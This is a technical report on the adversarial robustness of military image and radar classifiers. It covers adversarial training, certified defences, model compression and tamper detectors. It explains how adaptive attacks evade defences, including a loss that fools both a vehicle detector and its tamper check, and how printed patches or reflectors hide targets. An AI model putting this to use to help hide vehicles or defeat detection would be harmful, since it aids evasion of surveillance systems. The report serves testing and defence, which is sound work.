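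The obvious remedy is to use patches in the inner step of adversarial training. *IPG* (2025) describes such training for object detectors and reports very high scores for a detector tested on the exact patches it was trained on. These scores show that a detector can learn to cope with known patterns, but not that it can cope with a new one printed by an enemy. Even the patch defence by Wang and colleagues, which trained on random patterns, performed worse when the attacker varied the search.

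Later work has covered a wider range of attacks but has not found a training method that resists them all. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark of 16 models, nine attack types and 20 strengths, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the tester could always pick the most damaging attack. Talluri's own tests on leading CIFAR-10 models found a 23.5-point gap between average robustness and robustness to the worst attack. The average is relevant if the enemy chooses an attack at random, but an enemy who tries several and keeps the one that works will get closer to the worst case.

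Another approach is to retrain the model after an unexpected attack appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) adds new attack types to an already hardened model's training while trying to preserve its resistance to the old ones. It cites an earlier finding that a few well-chosen attacks can cover a whole family, since fine-tuning against two mathematical kinds of pixel change also protected against those in between. Elastic distortion and patches lie outside that family. Continual training also offers no guarantee against an attack type that isn't in its training data, as Talluri points out. Before retraining, an army would have to notice that it was losing detections, work out why, and recreate the attack well enough to train on it.

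Purification is an alternative to adversarial training. A generative model, which can produce new images like those it learned from, redraws each input before the classifier sees it, to try to remove whatever the attacker added. In the comparisons in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), purification coped better than adversarial training with unforeseen kinds of change. But when researchers used a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 to protect a classifier for CIFAR-100, a similar set of tiny photographs with more categories, both clean and robust accuracy dropped significantly. Moving from photographs to radar would be a far bigger change. Talluri adds that one leading form of purification collapsed in 2025 once attackers computed its gradients correctly.

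### Radar images and a budget from photography

Engineers can transfer adversarial training to a new sensor by reusing a hardened model or by using the same method to train a new model on the new sensor's data. Training a new model is the realistic option for radar.

In March 2026, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues at the University of Southern California applied adversarial training to synthetic aperture radar. Their system, ARMOR, is unrelated to the patch defence of the same name by Wang and colleagues. They trained three networks on MSTAR's ten types of military vehicle, with 2,747 images for training and 2,425 for testing, and on five types of ship from the FUSAR-Ship dataset. They generated the training attacks with ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under a 20-step version of the same attack, the hardened networks correctly classified 75% to 84% of the vehicle images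 and 39% to 42% of the ship images.

The vehicle figures are as high as the best on CIFAR-10, although the two tests are not equally hard. They can't establish that adversarial training transfers, in the sense of giving a net advantage, because the results include no networks with ordinary training. Undefended networks would probably have a robust accuracy close to zero, as they do on photographs, so the gain under attack is likely to be large. The loss of accuracy without an attack is harder to estimate. The adversarially trained AlexNet identified 92.29% of unaltered vehicles, while the best undefended networks reach about 99% on MSTAR, but those networks have different designs.

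The ship results need even more caution, because clean accuracy was only 45% to 55% and the researchers mention a severe imbalance between ship types. If one type made up 40% of the test images, a network that always chose that type would have 40% robust accuracy, since no attack could change its answer.

The budget, which limits how much an attack may change the image, is the deeper problem. Wickramasinghe and colleagues chose 8/255 because robustness researchers widely use it as a compromise between changes too faint for people to notice and changes strong enough to test a model properly. Both considerations come from photography, but an enemy who puts metal reflectors on a tank has little need to hide them from someone looking at the radar image.

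In radar, 8/255 doesn't correspond to a fixed physical change. The pixel values represent echo strengths, which software has scaled to a range from 0 to 1. Suppose the scale is proportional, with the brightest echo at 1 and a grassy field, a thousand times weaker, at 0.001. Adding 8/255, or about 0.031, makes the brightest echo 3% stronger and the field's echo about 32 times as strong. If the software instead uses a logarithmic scale that covers a millionfold range of strengths, the same budget allows every echo to become about 54% stronger or 35% weaker. Networks trained on the two scales are therefore trained against different physical changes, although both have a budget of 8/255.

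Neither version looks much like a reflector, which adds a few very bright spots and leaves most of the image alone. A reflector on the field in the first example might raise a pixel from 0.001 to 0.5, a change 16 times the budget. We can therefore learn little from the radar results about the reflector attacks that Lemeire and colleagues simulated. A better budget for radar would set how many reflectors the enemy can place, how large they are and where they can go. The inner search would then look for the worst arrangement of reflectors rather than pixels. This would be slower, but simulations like theirs show that it is possible.

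The same difficulty arises with other sensors. A thermal camera may adjust its contrast to fit the scene, so that black and white are 20°C apart at night and 100°C apart on a sunny day. A budget of 8/255 would then mean 0.6°C at night and 3.1°C by day. For a receiver that classifies radio signals, the natural budget is the ratio of the attacker's power to the signal's power at the antenna, which depends on the distance to the attacker's transmitter. An engineer could translate these budgets into a heated panel or a jammer of a certain size. Adversarial training might work well within these budgets, but radar results can't show whether it does.

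### The compressed model

A hardened radar network may be too large or slow for a satellite or a small aircraft. Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrank theirs by pruning, which removes parts of the network that contribute little, and by quantisation, which stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. The table compares the original and compressed networks.

| Network and data | Size in megabytes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
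|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, vehicles | 1.96 → 0.54 | 97.57% → 97.48% | 75.71% → 73.77% |
| AlexNet, vehicles | 228.12 → 12.50 | 92.29% → 92.41% | 75.42% → 73.11% |
| Two-Stream, vehicles | 1.01 → 0.18 | 94.76% → 94.06% | 83.79% → 82.47% |
| Attn-CNN, ships | 1.96 → 0.66 | 54.52% → 52.75% | 42.36% → 40.74% |
| AlexNet, ships | 228.12 → 17.88 | 44.96% → 44.56% | 39.04% → 38.99% |
| Two-Stream, ships | 1.01 → 0.24 | 52.05% → 51.40% | 41.81% → 41.29% |

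Pruning made AlexNet 18 times smaller and lowered its robust accuracy on vehicles by just over 2 points. But the method was designed to keep this loss small. The software attacked the network again after removing each part, and stopped pruning once robust accuracy had fallen by more than 5% of its original value. Ten more rounds of adversarial training then recovered some of the lost accuracy. A contractor who compresses a hardened model with standard tools, without these checks, has no reason to expect the same result.

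The target chip also affected robustness. When the researchers pruned Attn-CNN for speed on a large, reprogrammable chip, its robust accuracy on vehicles was 77.61%, slightly above the original. On a smaller chip, similar to those made for use in space, they pruned it harder, and robust accuracy fell to 70.76%. Clean accuracy on the smaller chip barely changed, from 97.53% to 97.15%, so an acceptance test without an attack would have missed the drop in robustness.

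Quantisation can also interfere with the attack. Rounding to whole numbers makes the network's output change in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and attacks that rely on it can fail. A careless tester could then mistake a failed attack for evidence of robustness. Testers can avoid this by using an unrounded version of the network to compute the attack's changes to the input, then running the altered input through the rounded version. They can also use a search that doesn't need gradients.

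### What the protection costs

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures, but the loss is easy to overlook when the models being compared have different designs. In the RobustBench table above, the hardened ImageNet model is 2 points more accurate on clean pictures than the undefended one because it uses Swin-L, a much stronger design than the undefended model's ResNet-50. Bunzel compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones and found that papers rarely report the difference in clean accuracy. Where the same design was available for comparison, the average loss at the usual attack budgets was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

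These averages include old models, and Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of retraining every model in the same way. The newest models lose less, and one ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 may be a warning for military use, where the task is often to tell similar vehicles apart. Whether a loss of 8 points is worth accepting depends mainly on how often the enemy attacks the model.

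Extra training data, where it exists, reduces the loss of accuracy. Ecosyste.ms' tables include results from one research group that trained the same design, WideResNet-70-16, with and without extra images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. Two later leaders used 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10's own training set, according to an older copy of the leaderboard on security researcher Carlini's website. MSTAR offers only 2,747 radar images. A generative model trained on so few could hardly produce millions of useful new ones, and radar simulators introduce their own differences from real images.

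Adversarial training takes longer when it uses more steps to search for each attack. Ordinary training makes one pass through the network for each batch of images to compute a gradient and update the weights. Adversarial training makes about 11 passes with ten PGD steps, and about 31 with the 30 steps that Kang and colleagues used against elastic distortion. If a detector normally takes eight hours to retrain, the ten-step version would take nearly four days on the same computers. That is a serious disadvantage for a force that hopes to adapt to a new kind of camouflage overnight, as Maven's suppliers did with new terrain. Fine-tuning an existing hardened model would be quicker, but testers would then have to check that it still resists the older attacks.

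### What a tester must measure again

A tester who receives a hardened model needs to compare it with a baseline model of the same design that had ordinary training on the same sensor data. The tester should compress both models the same way and run them on the same chip, because figures measured before these steps don't apply to the model that will be deployed.

The supplier needs to express the budget as something the enemy can do, such as placing a certain number of reflectors or creating a temperature difference. If the supplier can't, the tester should treat the published robust accuracy as evidence only about a laboratory attack. The tester then has to attack both copies with changes that weren't used in training. For an overhead camera, these should include a printed patch, netting, a slight bending of the image, and fog, each at several strengths. Reporting the worst result beside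 the average is better than combining them into a single score.

Detecting a difference of one or two percentage points requires a large test set. At a robust accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points either way with 2,425 images and about 6 points with 200. Most of the losses from compression on MSTAR are close to the 1.7-point margin. Testers can get a more precise comparison from the same number of images by counting the images on which only one of the two copies of the model resists the attack.

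Testers also have to rebuild the attacks against the new weights after every retraining, because attacks made for an older version usually do less damage.

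## What does a mathematical guarantee of robustness cover in the field?

The robust accuracy measured for an adversarially trained model holds only until someone finds a better attack. Certified robustness instead provides a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's output for a given input. The set might contain every change below a certain size, or every patch that covers up to 2% of the image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a guarantee that engineers can compute on the deployed model. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right and for which it has such a proof.

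For the changes it covers, a proof holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot establish. Most proofs so far cover only changes much smaller than a printed sheet on a car's roof.

### How noise produces a guarantee

Randomised smoothing is a popular method because it works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for it. The software makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. From the votes, the software calculates $p$, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. With two classes and $p$ above one half, no change to the picture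 smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, and the size of a change is its $L_2$ norm. Cohen and colleagues use the same formula for more than two classes by assuming the worst, which is that all the other votes go to a single rival.

The formula works because an attack $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by the same amount in the same direction. Even for the classifier most vulnerable to that shift, the winning label's probability falls no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as the attack is smaller than $R$.

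Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and $p$ is 0.9. $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.32. An attack of size 0.2 could lower the winning label's probability to 68% at worst, so the answer would not change.

Now suppose someone adds a colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels that shifts each of the 300 values it covers by 0.5. The size of this change is $0.5\sqrt{300}$, or about 8.7, which is some 27 times the radius, so the guarantee, though still true, doesn't apply to the patch.

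More noise can't close a gap this large. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about $3.8\sigma$. To reach 8.7, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2.3, more than twice the range from black to white, and the vehicle would be hard to recognise. A higher-resolution camera doesn't help much either, because although larger pictures tolerate more noise, the same patch covers more pixels, so the radius needed to cover it also grows.

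A radius of 0.32 is also small for changes spread over the whole picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they all change equally, the radius covers a change of only about a fifth of one brightness step out of 255 in each value. Adversarial training usually allows for changes of up to eight steps per value.

Certified accuracy has improved since Cohen and colleagues (2019) certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to clean up each noisy copy before classification, and trains the classifier on the worst errors that model makes. This method reached 74% and 29% at the same radii, although it was tested on only 100 images. Even a radius of 3 is about a third of what the small patch requires.

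### Running the noise on board

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) puts the graphics-card time for certifying 50,000 images this way at over 1,500 hours. A laboratory can do that work before deployment, but the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which labels noisy copies of each picture and takes a majority vote. The drone must therefore do the same for every picture in the field, or the guarantee doesn't cover the model it is running.

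Classifying an image by vote takes fewer copies than certifying the result. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier answered in 0.15 seconds on a desktop graphics card, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An onboard computer that can run the network 50 times a second would need two seconds for 100 copies and more than three minutes for 10,000. In two seconds, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 metres. An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, and for an enemy who wants to hide a truck, an abstention may be as useful as a wrong answer.

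Some certificates take less computation but offer weaker guarantees. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a quick check calibrated on example images. At a radius of 0.14, this cuts the runs per image from 2,000 to 51 but certifies 56% of ImageNet images instead of 70%. The guarantee also holds only on average, so that over many inputs the check approves an answer changed by an attack at most 5% of the time. It requires the calibration images to come from the same distribution as the unaltered images in use. This is a serious weakness for military use, because a check calibrated on summer pictures would lose its guarantee over snow.

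Another option is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the network can amplify a change to its input. If a change of size 1 can reduce the winning label's lead by at most 2 points, a lead of 3 points is safe against any change smaller than 1.5. Certifying an input this way takes a single run of the network, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that such methods work with fewer network designs and often certify smaller changes than smoothing does.

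Smoothing has done badly on radar images so far. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 500 of MSTAR's vehicle images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90% to 29%. With noise of 0.002, accuracy was 99% without an attack and zero under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.005. This is consistent with the guarantee, because noise of 0.002 can certify a radius of only about 0.008, even with 100,000 noisy copies, while a change of 0.005 to every pixel of a 128-by-128 image has a size of 0.64.

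The loss of clean accuracy may come as much from training as from radar. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, because a network that has never seen noise handles it badly, whereas Brignac and colleagues smoothed a pretrained classifier. The alternative Brignac and colleagues propose replaces the noisy copies with artificial radar views of the vehicle from other angles. With ten views, it scored 94% under the same attack. But it has no certificate, and they leave attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence to future work.

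### Guarantees that limit the area of a patch

A patch can change a few pixels by any amount, so a useful guarantee limits the patch's area rather than the size of each pixel change. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022 that works with any image classifier, provides such a guarantee by blacking out parts of the picture. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with square patches that covered 2.4% of the picture. They used 36 overlapping masks, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is.

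To certify a picture, the tester runs the classifier on a clean copy once for each mask and once for each pair of masks, 666 runs in total. If all 666 answers are correct, no single patch of that size can change the defended answer.

The proof is short. In use, the defence first applies each mask alone. One mask hides the patch completely, so the classifier receives exactly the same input as in the laboratory and gives the correct label. Masks that leave the patch visible may produce a wrong label. When the labels disagree, the defence checks each minority label by adding each of the other masks in turn to the mask that produced it. A wrong minority label fails this check because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the minority label came from the mask that hides the patch, it is correct and stays the same whichever mask is added, so the defence returns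 it as the answer.

The proof is as valid for traffic signs as for ImageNet, but it applies to a very different share of the pictures. With ordinary classifiers, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30 and 80 look the same. When they retrained the classifiers on pictures with pairs of masks, the certified share rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%. Military vehicles could cause the same problem if two types differ mainly in a turret or launcher that one mask can hide.

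*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares several recent defences on ImageNet. The table adds the ImageNet result that *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports for PatchCleanser, and Saxena and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50. The networks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Defence | Pictures | Patch area | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
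| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| VOT-CrossCert | ImageNet | 2% | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

MRCert takes 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one graphics card, or about two and a half seconds each. Zhou and colleagues report 38 to 41 hours for two of the other methods.

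Lyu and colleagues report a much higher figure for their own defence, CertMask, which they say certifies 75.5% of ImageNet with a single round of masks. Their theorems show that enough masks cover every possible patch, but not that the vote afterwards recovers the correct label. Suppose six masks hide the patch, and the classifier gives the correct label for each. The rule selects a label with exactly six votes. If the classifier also gives the correct label under a seventh mask that leaves the patch visible, that label has seven votes, and the rule falls back on the majority, which the attacker may control. The theorems don't exclude this case, so an assurance team shouldn't accept the 75.5% as certified without a further proof.

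A certified defence also has to outperform the ordinary network. Saxena and colleagues' retrained and defended ResNet-50 scored 85.7% on signs with adversarial patches, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary network without a defence. On clean signs it scored 93.7%, compared with 99.2%. By the same break-even calculation as before, the defence improves overall accuracy once more than about 38% of signs carry patches. The patches were placed at random and may not have been the most damaging, so a more determined attacker would probably lower that share. PatchCleanser without the retraining was less accurate than no defence on both clean and patched signs.

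All these certified accuracies are calculated on clean pictures with known labels, but a drone may receive a picture that already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches and tested defences on those where the patch fooled the undefended model. PatchCURE often recovered the correct label, but it could not certify any of these pictures, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no existing defence of its type can. MRCert, which applies up to four masks at once, recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% of them when the patches were 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when they were 32 pixels wide.

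### Certificates for object detectors

Classifier certificates apply only once someone has found the object and cropped the picture around it. A drone's detector has to find the vehicle itself, and fewer certificates exist for that task.

*DetectorGuard* (2021) defends against patches that hide objects. For each object it certifies, the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alert, whatever pattern the attacker prints. An alert is less useful than a detection, and an enemy could deliberately trigger many of them. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, 2022) runs an ordinary detector on masked versions of the picture, without needing to know the patch's size or shape. This raised certified robustness by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier work and reduced performance on unattacked images by about 1%. Both guarantees cover only missed objects, so neither would stop a detector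 from reporting a decoy.

Other work certifies detectors against small pixel changes. *LipSSD* (2026) describes median smoothing, which adapts randomised smoothing to the position and label of each bounding box. It also describes a certified runway detector that works on crops of only 128 by 128 pixels.

Aviation also provides a rare example of a robustness certificate stated in physical units. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests whether small camera movements could change the output of a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. The method certified 16% of test images against shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of one degree, but a drone moves by more than that in a light wind. Nobody had trained this network for robustness, and the lack of a proof doesn't mean that the output would change.

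### What a proof adds to an attack test

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends patch certificates to images with several labels, points out that future adaptive attacks cannot compromise a certified defence within its threat model.

This guarantee matters more to an army than to most users because an enemy who captures a drone can study the model for months and try thousands of patterns. None that fits within the permitted area will change a certified answer, so the certificate covers one part of the enemy's response. Randomised smoothing needs fresh noise for every picture. If engineers fix the random numbers to save computation, an enemy with a captured drone could design an attack around them.

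A certificate is also useful alongside an attack test because it adds a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, while the attack gives only an upper one. On patched traffic signs, the defended ResNet-50 kept 85.7% accuracy under the strongest attack Saxena and colleagues tried, and the proof guarantees 60.0%. Its accuracy against the worst possible patch of that size lies between those figures.

### When a certificate can support a safety claim

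The permitted set has to cover a threat that someone can describe physically. Seen from above, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 8 square metres, so a patch filling 2% of a picture cropped closely around it is a sheet about 40 centimetres square. The A0 sheet in the aerial patch trials covers one square metre, or 12% of the crop. Saxena and colleagues' masks are more than three times the area of the patch. At that ratio, a mask for the A0 sheet would hide 40% of the crop, and a pair would hide up to 80%. Smaller masks are possible, but the defence then needs more masks and more runs.

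The number of patches also matters. Zhou and colleagues report that neither VOT-CrossCert nor PatchCURE could certify any 224-by-224 picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels. A certificate for one patch doesn't cover the three strips that researchers have laid around cars, nor does it cover netting over the whole vehicle or weather. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that guarantees based on pixel changes or simple geometry can't capture weather, and proposes certifying changes described in words instead.

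The certified share on mission data has to be high enough to support the safety claim. A certified accuracy of 60% can't by itself support a claim that a detector finds nine patched trucks in ten, even though the true figure may be higher. The ImageNet result can't replace a missing military one, as the traffic-sign tests showed. The team should also report the certified share for each vehicle type, because a good average could hide a failure on one of them. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, none of the 651 speed-limit signs had a certificate under ordinary training.

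The onboard computer has to process the same number of noisy copies or masks per image as the certified version. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs between 36 and 666 model runs per image, which takes 0.7 to 13 seconds at 50 runs a second. Smoothing certificates also have a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1% per image.

Finally, a certified answer can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works at Australia's defence science agency, give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which would earn a certificate every time and be useless. More realistically, if a model misclassifies a truck under netting as a civilian lorry, the certificate may guarantee that small changes won't correct the mistake. Testers can exclude wrong answers in the laboratory, where they know the correct labels, but nobody knows them in the field.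 Cullen and colleagues warn that users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They also advise restricting access to certificates, because attackers can use them to work out where to look for changes that would fool the model.

They argue that an operator can currently get reliable information only from a missing certificate. This fits Zhou and colleagues' proof that if a clean picture qualifies for a PatchCURE certificate, any single patch of the permitted size that fools the underlying model also removes the certificate. A drone could therefore send every picture without a certificate to an analyst. But at PatchCURE's certified accuracy on ImageNet, it could also send up to 47% of unpatched pictures.

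## Can methods that detect tampering be relied on in operations?

Sending every picture without a certificate to an analyst is a crude way to detect tampering, because most of the flagged pictures may be harmless. More selective methods check each input for signs of an attack, compare readings from different sensors, or scan the model for behaviour planted during training. They can catch an enemy who reuses an old attack, but none is reliable enough to use alone. Attackers who know about a check have usually found a way past it. Attacks are also so rare in most footage that even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms.

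### How input checks work

An adversarial-example detector, called a tamper detector here to avoid confusion with vehicle detectors, is a separate program that decides whether someone has tampered with an input. Some tamper detectors read the protected model's activations, which are the numbers its inner layers compute. A patch that hides a truck has to change some of these numbers, and the change may be unlike anything that clean pictures produce.

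A tamper detector of this type is built around one network. *GraphRectify* (2026) proposes a way to move a detector to a different network. An army that retrains its vehicle detector overnight, as Maven's suppliers did, would also have to adapt and retest its tamper detector by morning.

Input cleaning, which includes PAD and purification, is meant to remove tampering rather than report it. (Prompt filters are a rough equivalent for language models.) Cleaning takes none of the operator's time, but it can erase something important without anyone noticing.

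Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ too much from the training data, whether the cause is snow or enemy tampering. A detector might measure how far the model's activations for an image are from its activations for the training images. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) lists out-of-distribution detection as a remedy for training data that don't match the real world. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass and the other 5% trigger false alarms.

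Good camouflage may look familiar. A truck under netting can look like a bush, and the training data may contain thousands of bushes. Shaya's proposed check on the radar's viewing angle avoids this problem in a narrow case, because nothing the enemy puts on the vehicle can change that angle.

### Why attackers get past them

Suppose that $C$ is the vehicle detector's confidence that a truck is present, $D$ is the tamper detector's score, and an alarm sounds when $D$ exceeds $\tau$. An attacker who ignores the tamper detector looks for the change $\delta$ that makes $C$ as small as possible. An attacker who knows about it minimises

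$$C(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ D(x+\delta)-\tau\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily an alarm counts. The second term disappears as soon as the alarm stays silent.

An attacker can usually make a patch that evades both the object detector and the tamper detector. Suppose both have a threshold of 0.50. A patch designed only to fool the object detector might hide a truck by lowering the detection confidence to 0.14, but its tamper score of 0.95 would raise an alarm. A patch designed against both might give a confidence of 0.35 and a tamper score of 0.40. This patch lowers the confidence less, but the truck still goes unreported and no alarm sounds.

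Researchers have repeatedly circumvented detection methods and other defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences of various kinds that a leading conference had accepted that year, and circumvented all seven that relied on obfuscated gradients.

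A defence obfuscates gradients when it stops an attacker from computing a useful direction in which to change the input, even though changes that would fool the model still exist. Both the rounding used in compressed networks and added random noise do this. An attacker can often recover a useful direction by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation or, if the defence adds noise, by averaging over many random draws.

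By 2020, researchers knew they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen recently published defences whose developers had attempted such tests, and circumvented all of them. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, which limits what a platform such as the UK's Model Arena can show.

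Together, the three reviews broke 30 of 32 defences, so a developer's own report of success is weak evidence. The reviewers did not choose these defences at random, so the figure is not a failure rate for the whole field.

Defence guidance does not yet fully reflect this history. The European Defence Agency's annex of May 2025 still lists gradient masking among its defensive techniques, describing it as obfuscating the model so that an attacker cannot know its gradient. The annex advises combining several remedies, but a project team that followed its list could still adopt a method whose main weakness researchers had demonstrated seven years earlier.

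### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent test of patch defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They tested 11 defences against 13 ways of making patches, on 11 object detectors, and built a set of 94,000 patched pictures. Without a defence, the average precision for detecting people was 30.7%. The table shows how five of the defences changed that figure and how they fared against adaptive attacks.

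| Defence | How it finds a patch | Average precision, ordinary patches | Against an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Compares the picture with what a generative model learned from clean ones | 76.5% | More easily affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | Looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1% | Largely unaffected |
| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between pixels, and smooths them | 71.6% | Bypassed by making the patch smoother |
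| SAC | Uses a network trained to outline patches | 60.9% | Easily bypassed |
| DIFFender | Uses a generative model that works partly at random | 56.2% | Relatively robust |

The better defences more than doubled the score against ordinary patches. Differences in what the defences look for could explain the results against adaptive attacks. LGS relies on a feature that a patch can do without, so the attacker removes it. Zmask and Jedi look for properties that most patches need to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

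PAD's result needs more caution. Zheng and colleagues attribute it partly to the large, complex model inside PAD, which makes gradients hard to optimise, and they attribute DIFFender's result to its randomness. Earlier defences looked robust for the same two reasons until someone built a better attack. The purification methods that Kassis and colleagues broke in 2025 used diffusion models, as DIFFender does. According to Talluri, even a majority vote over several cleaned copies did not stop the attack, and a second group confirmed the result independently. This does not prove that PAD or DIFFender would fail, but their resistance so far could reflect the difficulty of the attack more than the strength of the defence.

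PAD is also slow. It takes about 30 seconds per picture, compared with about 70 milliseconds for NutNet, and a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves more than 300 metres in 30 seconds. When Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone, most defences that had done well on screen still worked, but several overtook PAD because it tended to mistake people for patches and black them out. They took the photographs from at most 9 metres away, so the results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform for a drone at 60 metres or more.

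Accuracy at finding patches was a poor guide to how well a defence protected against attacks. NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but the fewest attacks succeeded against NutNet. A guideline that ranked products by patch-finding accuracy would have put NAPGuard first instead of NutNet.

In the same benchmark, Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their more varied collection of patches, then tested them on two types absent from its training set. On one type, SAC's score rose from 4% to 71% and NAPGuard's from 52% to 73%, but Adyolo's rose only from 18% to 22%. More varied training data can help against unfamiliar patches, though not with every design. The test used existing patterns rather than new ones made to beat the retrained defences.

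Some claims that a detector works assume that the attacker wants to stay unnoticed. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes a detector that monitors the series of queries a model receives, since an attacker without the model's weights has to try many similar inputs. An adaptive attack succeeded only by adding a lot of noise, which the paper says defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack. That may be true for a photograph uploaded to a website, but an army hiding a truck doesn't mind if the covering looks strange, provided that the drone misses it. The detector also would not help once a drone is captured, because enemy engineers could switch the detector off.

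*Learning to Verify* (November 2026) recommends that, for a credible test, testers attack each detector directly, check that the attack stays within its stated limits, and report how often the attack fools the underlying model. Without that last figure, a detector's high score may only reflect weak attacks. The paper also notes that when the attacker has full knowledge, detecting tampering can be as difficult as classifying tampered inputs correctly, so adding a detector may leave the defender with an equally hard problem.

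### One true alarm in a hundred

Even a tamper detector that nobody tries to evade can be hard to use. Suppose that it catches 99% of attacked frames, raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones, and watches footage in which one frame in 10,000 is under attack. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}=\frac{0.99\times0.0001}{0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx 0.0098,$$

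where $s$ is the share of attacks it catches, $f$ is the false alarm rate and $p$ is the share of frames under attack. In a million frames, it raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 100 is right.

At ten frames a second, a million frames is almost 28 hours of video. The 99 true alarms could all come from a single truck in view for ten seconds, while the operator gets about 360 false alarms an hour. If each takes 20 seconds to check, every hour of video requires two hours of checking. An operator could sensibly stop checking the alarms, but would then probably miss the truck. Maven's first users in Somalia disconnected software that they found useless, and operators could easily do the same with a tamper detector like this one.

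The false alarm rate has to fall from one frame in 100 to about one in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be true. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are true. Requiring alarms in several consecutive frames would remove random errors, but a strange-looking tarpaulin may set off the detector in every frame.

Alarms would be much more reliable if attacks were common. With one frame in ten under attack, about 92% of alarms would be correct. The same detector could therefore be useful around an enemy depot but a nuisance on a routine patrol. It could also help analysts after a flight, when they don't have to make decisions in seconds. By reviewing only the flagged frames, they would find 99% of the attacked frames while looking at about 1% of the video.

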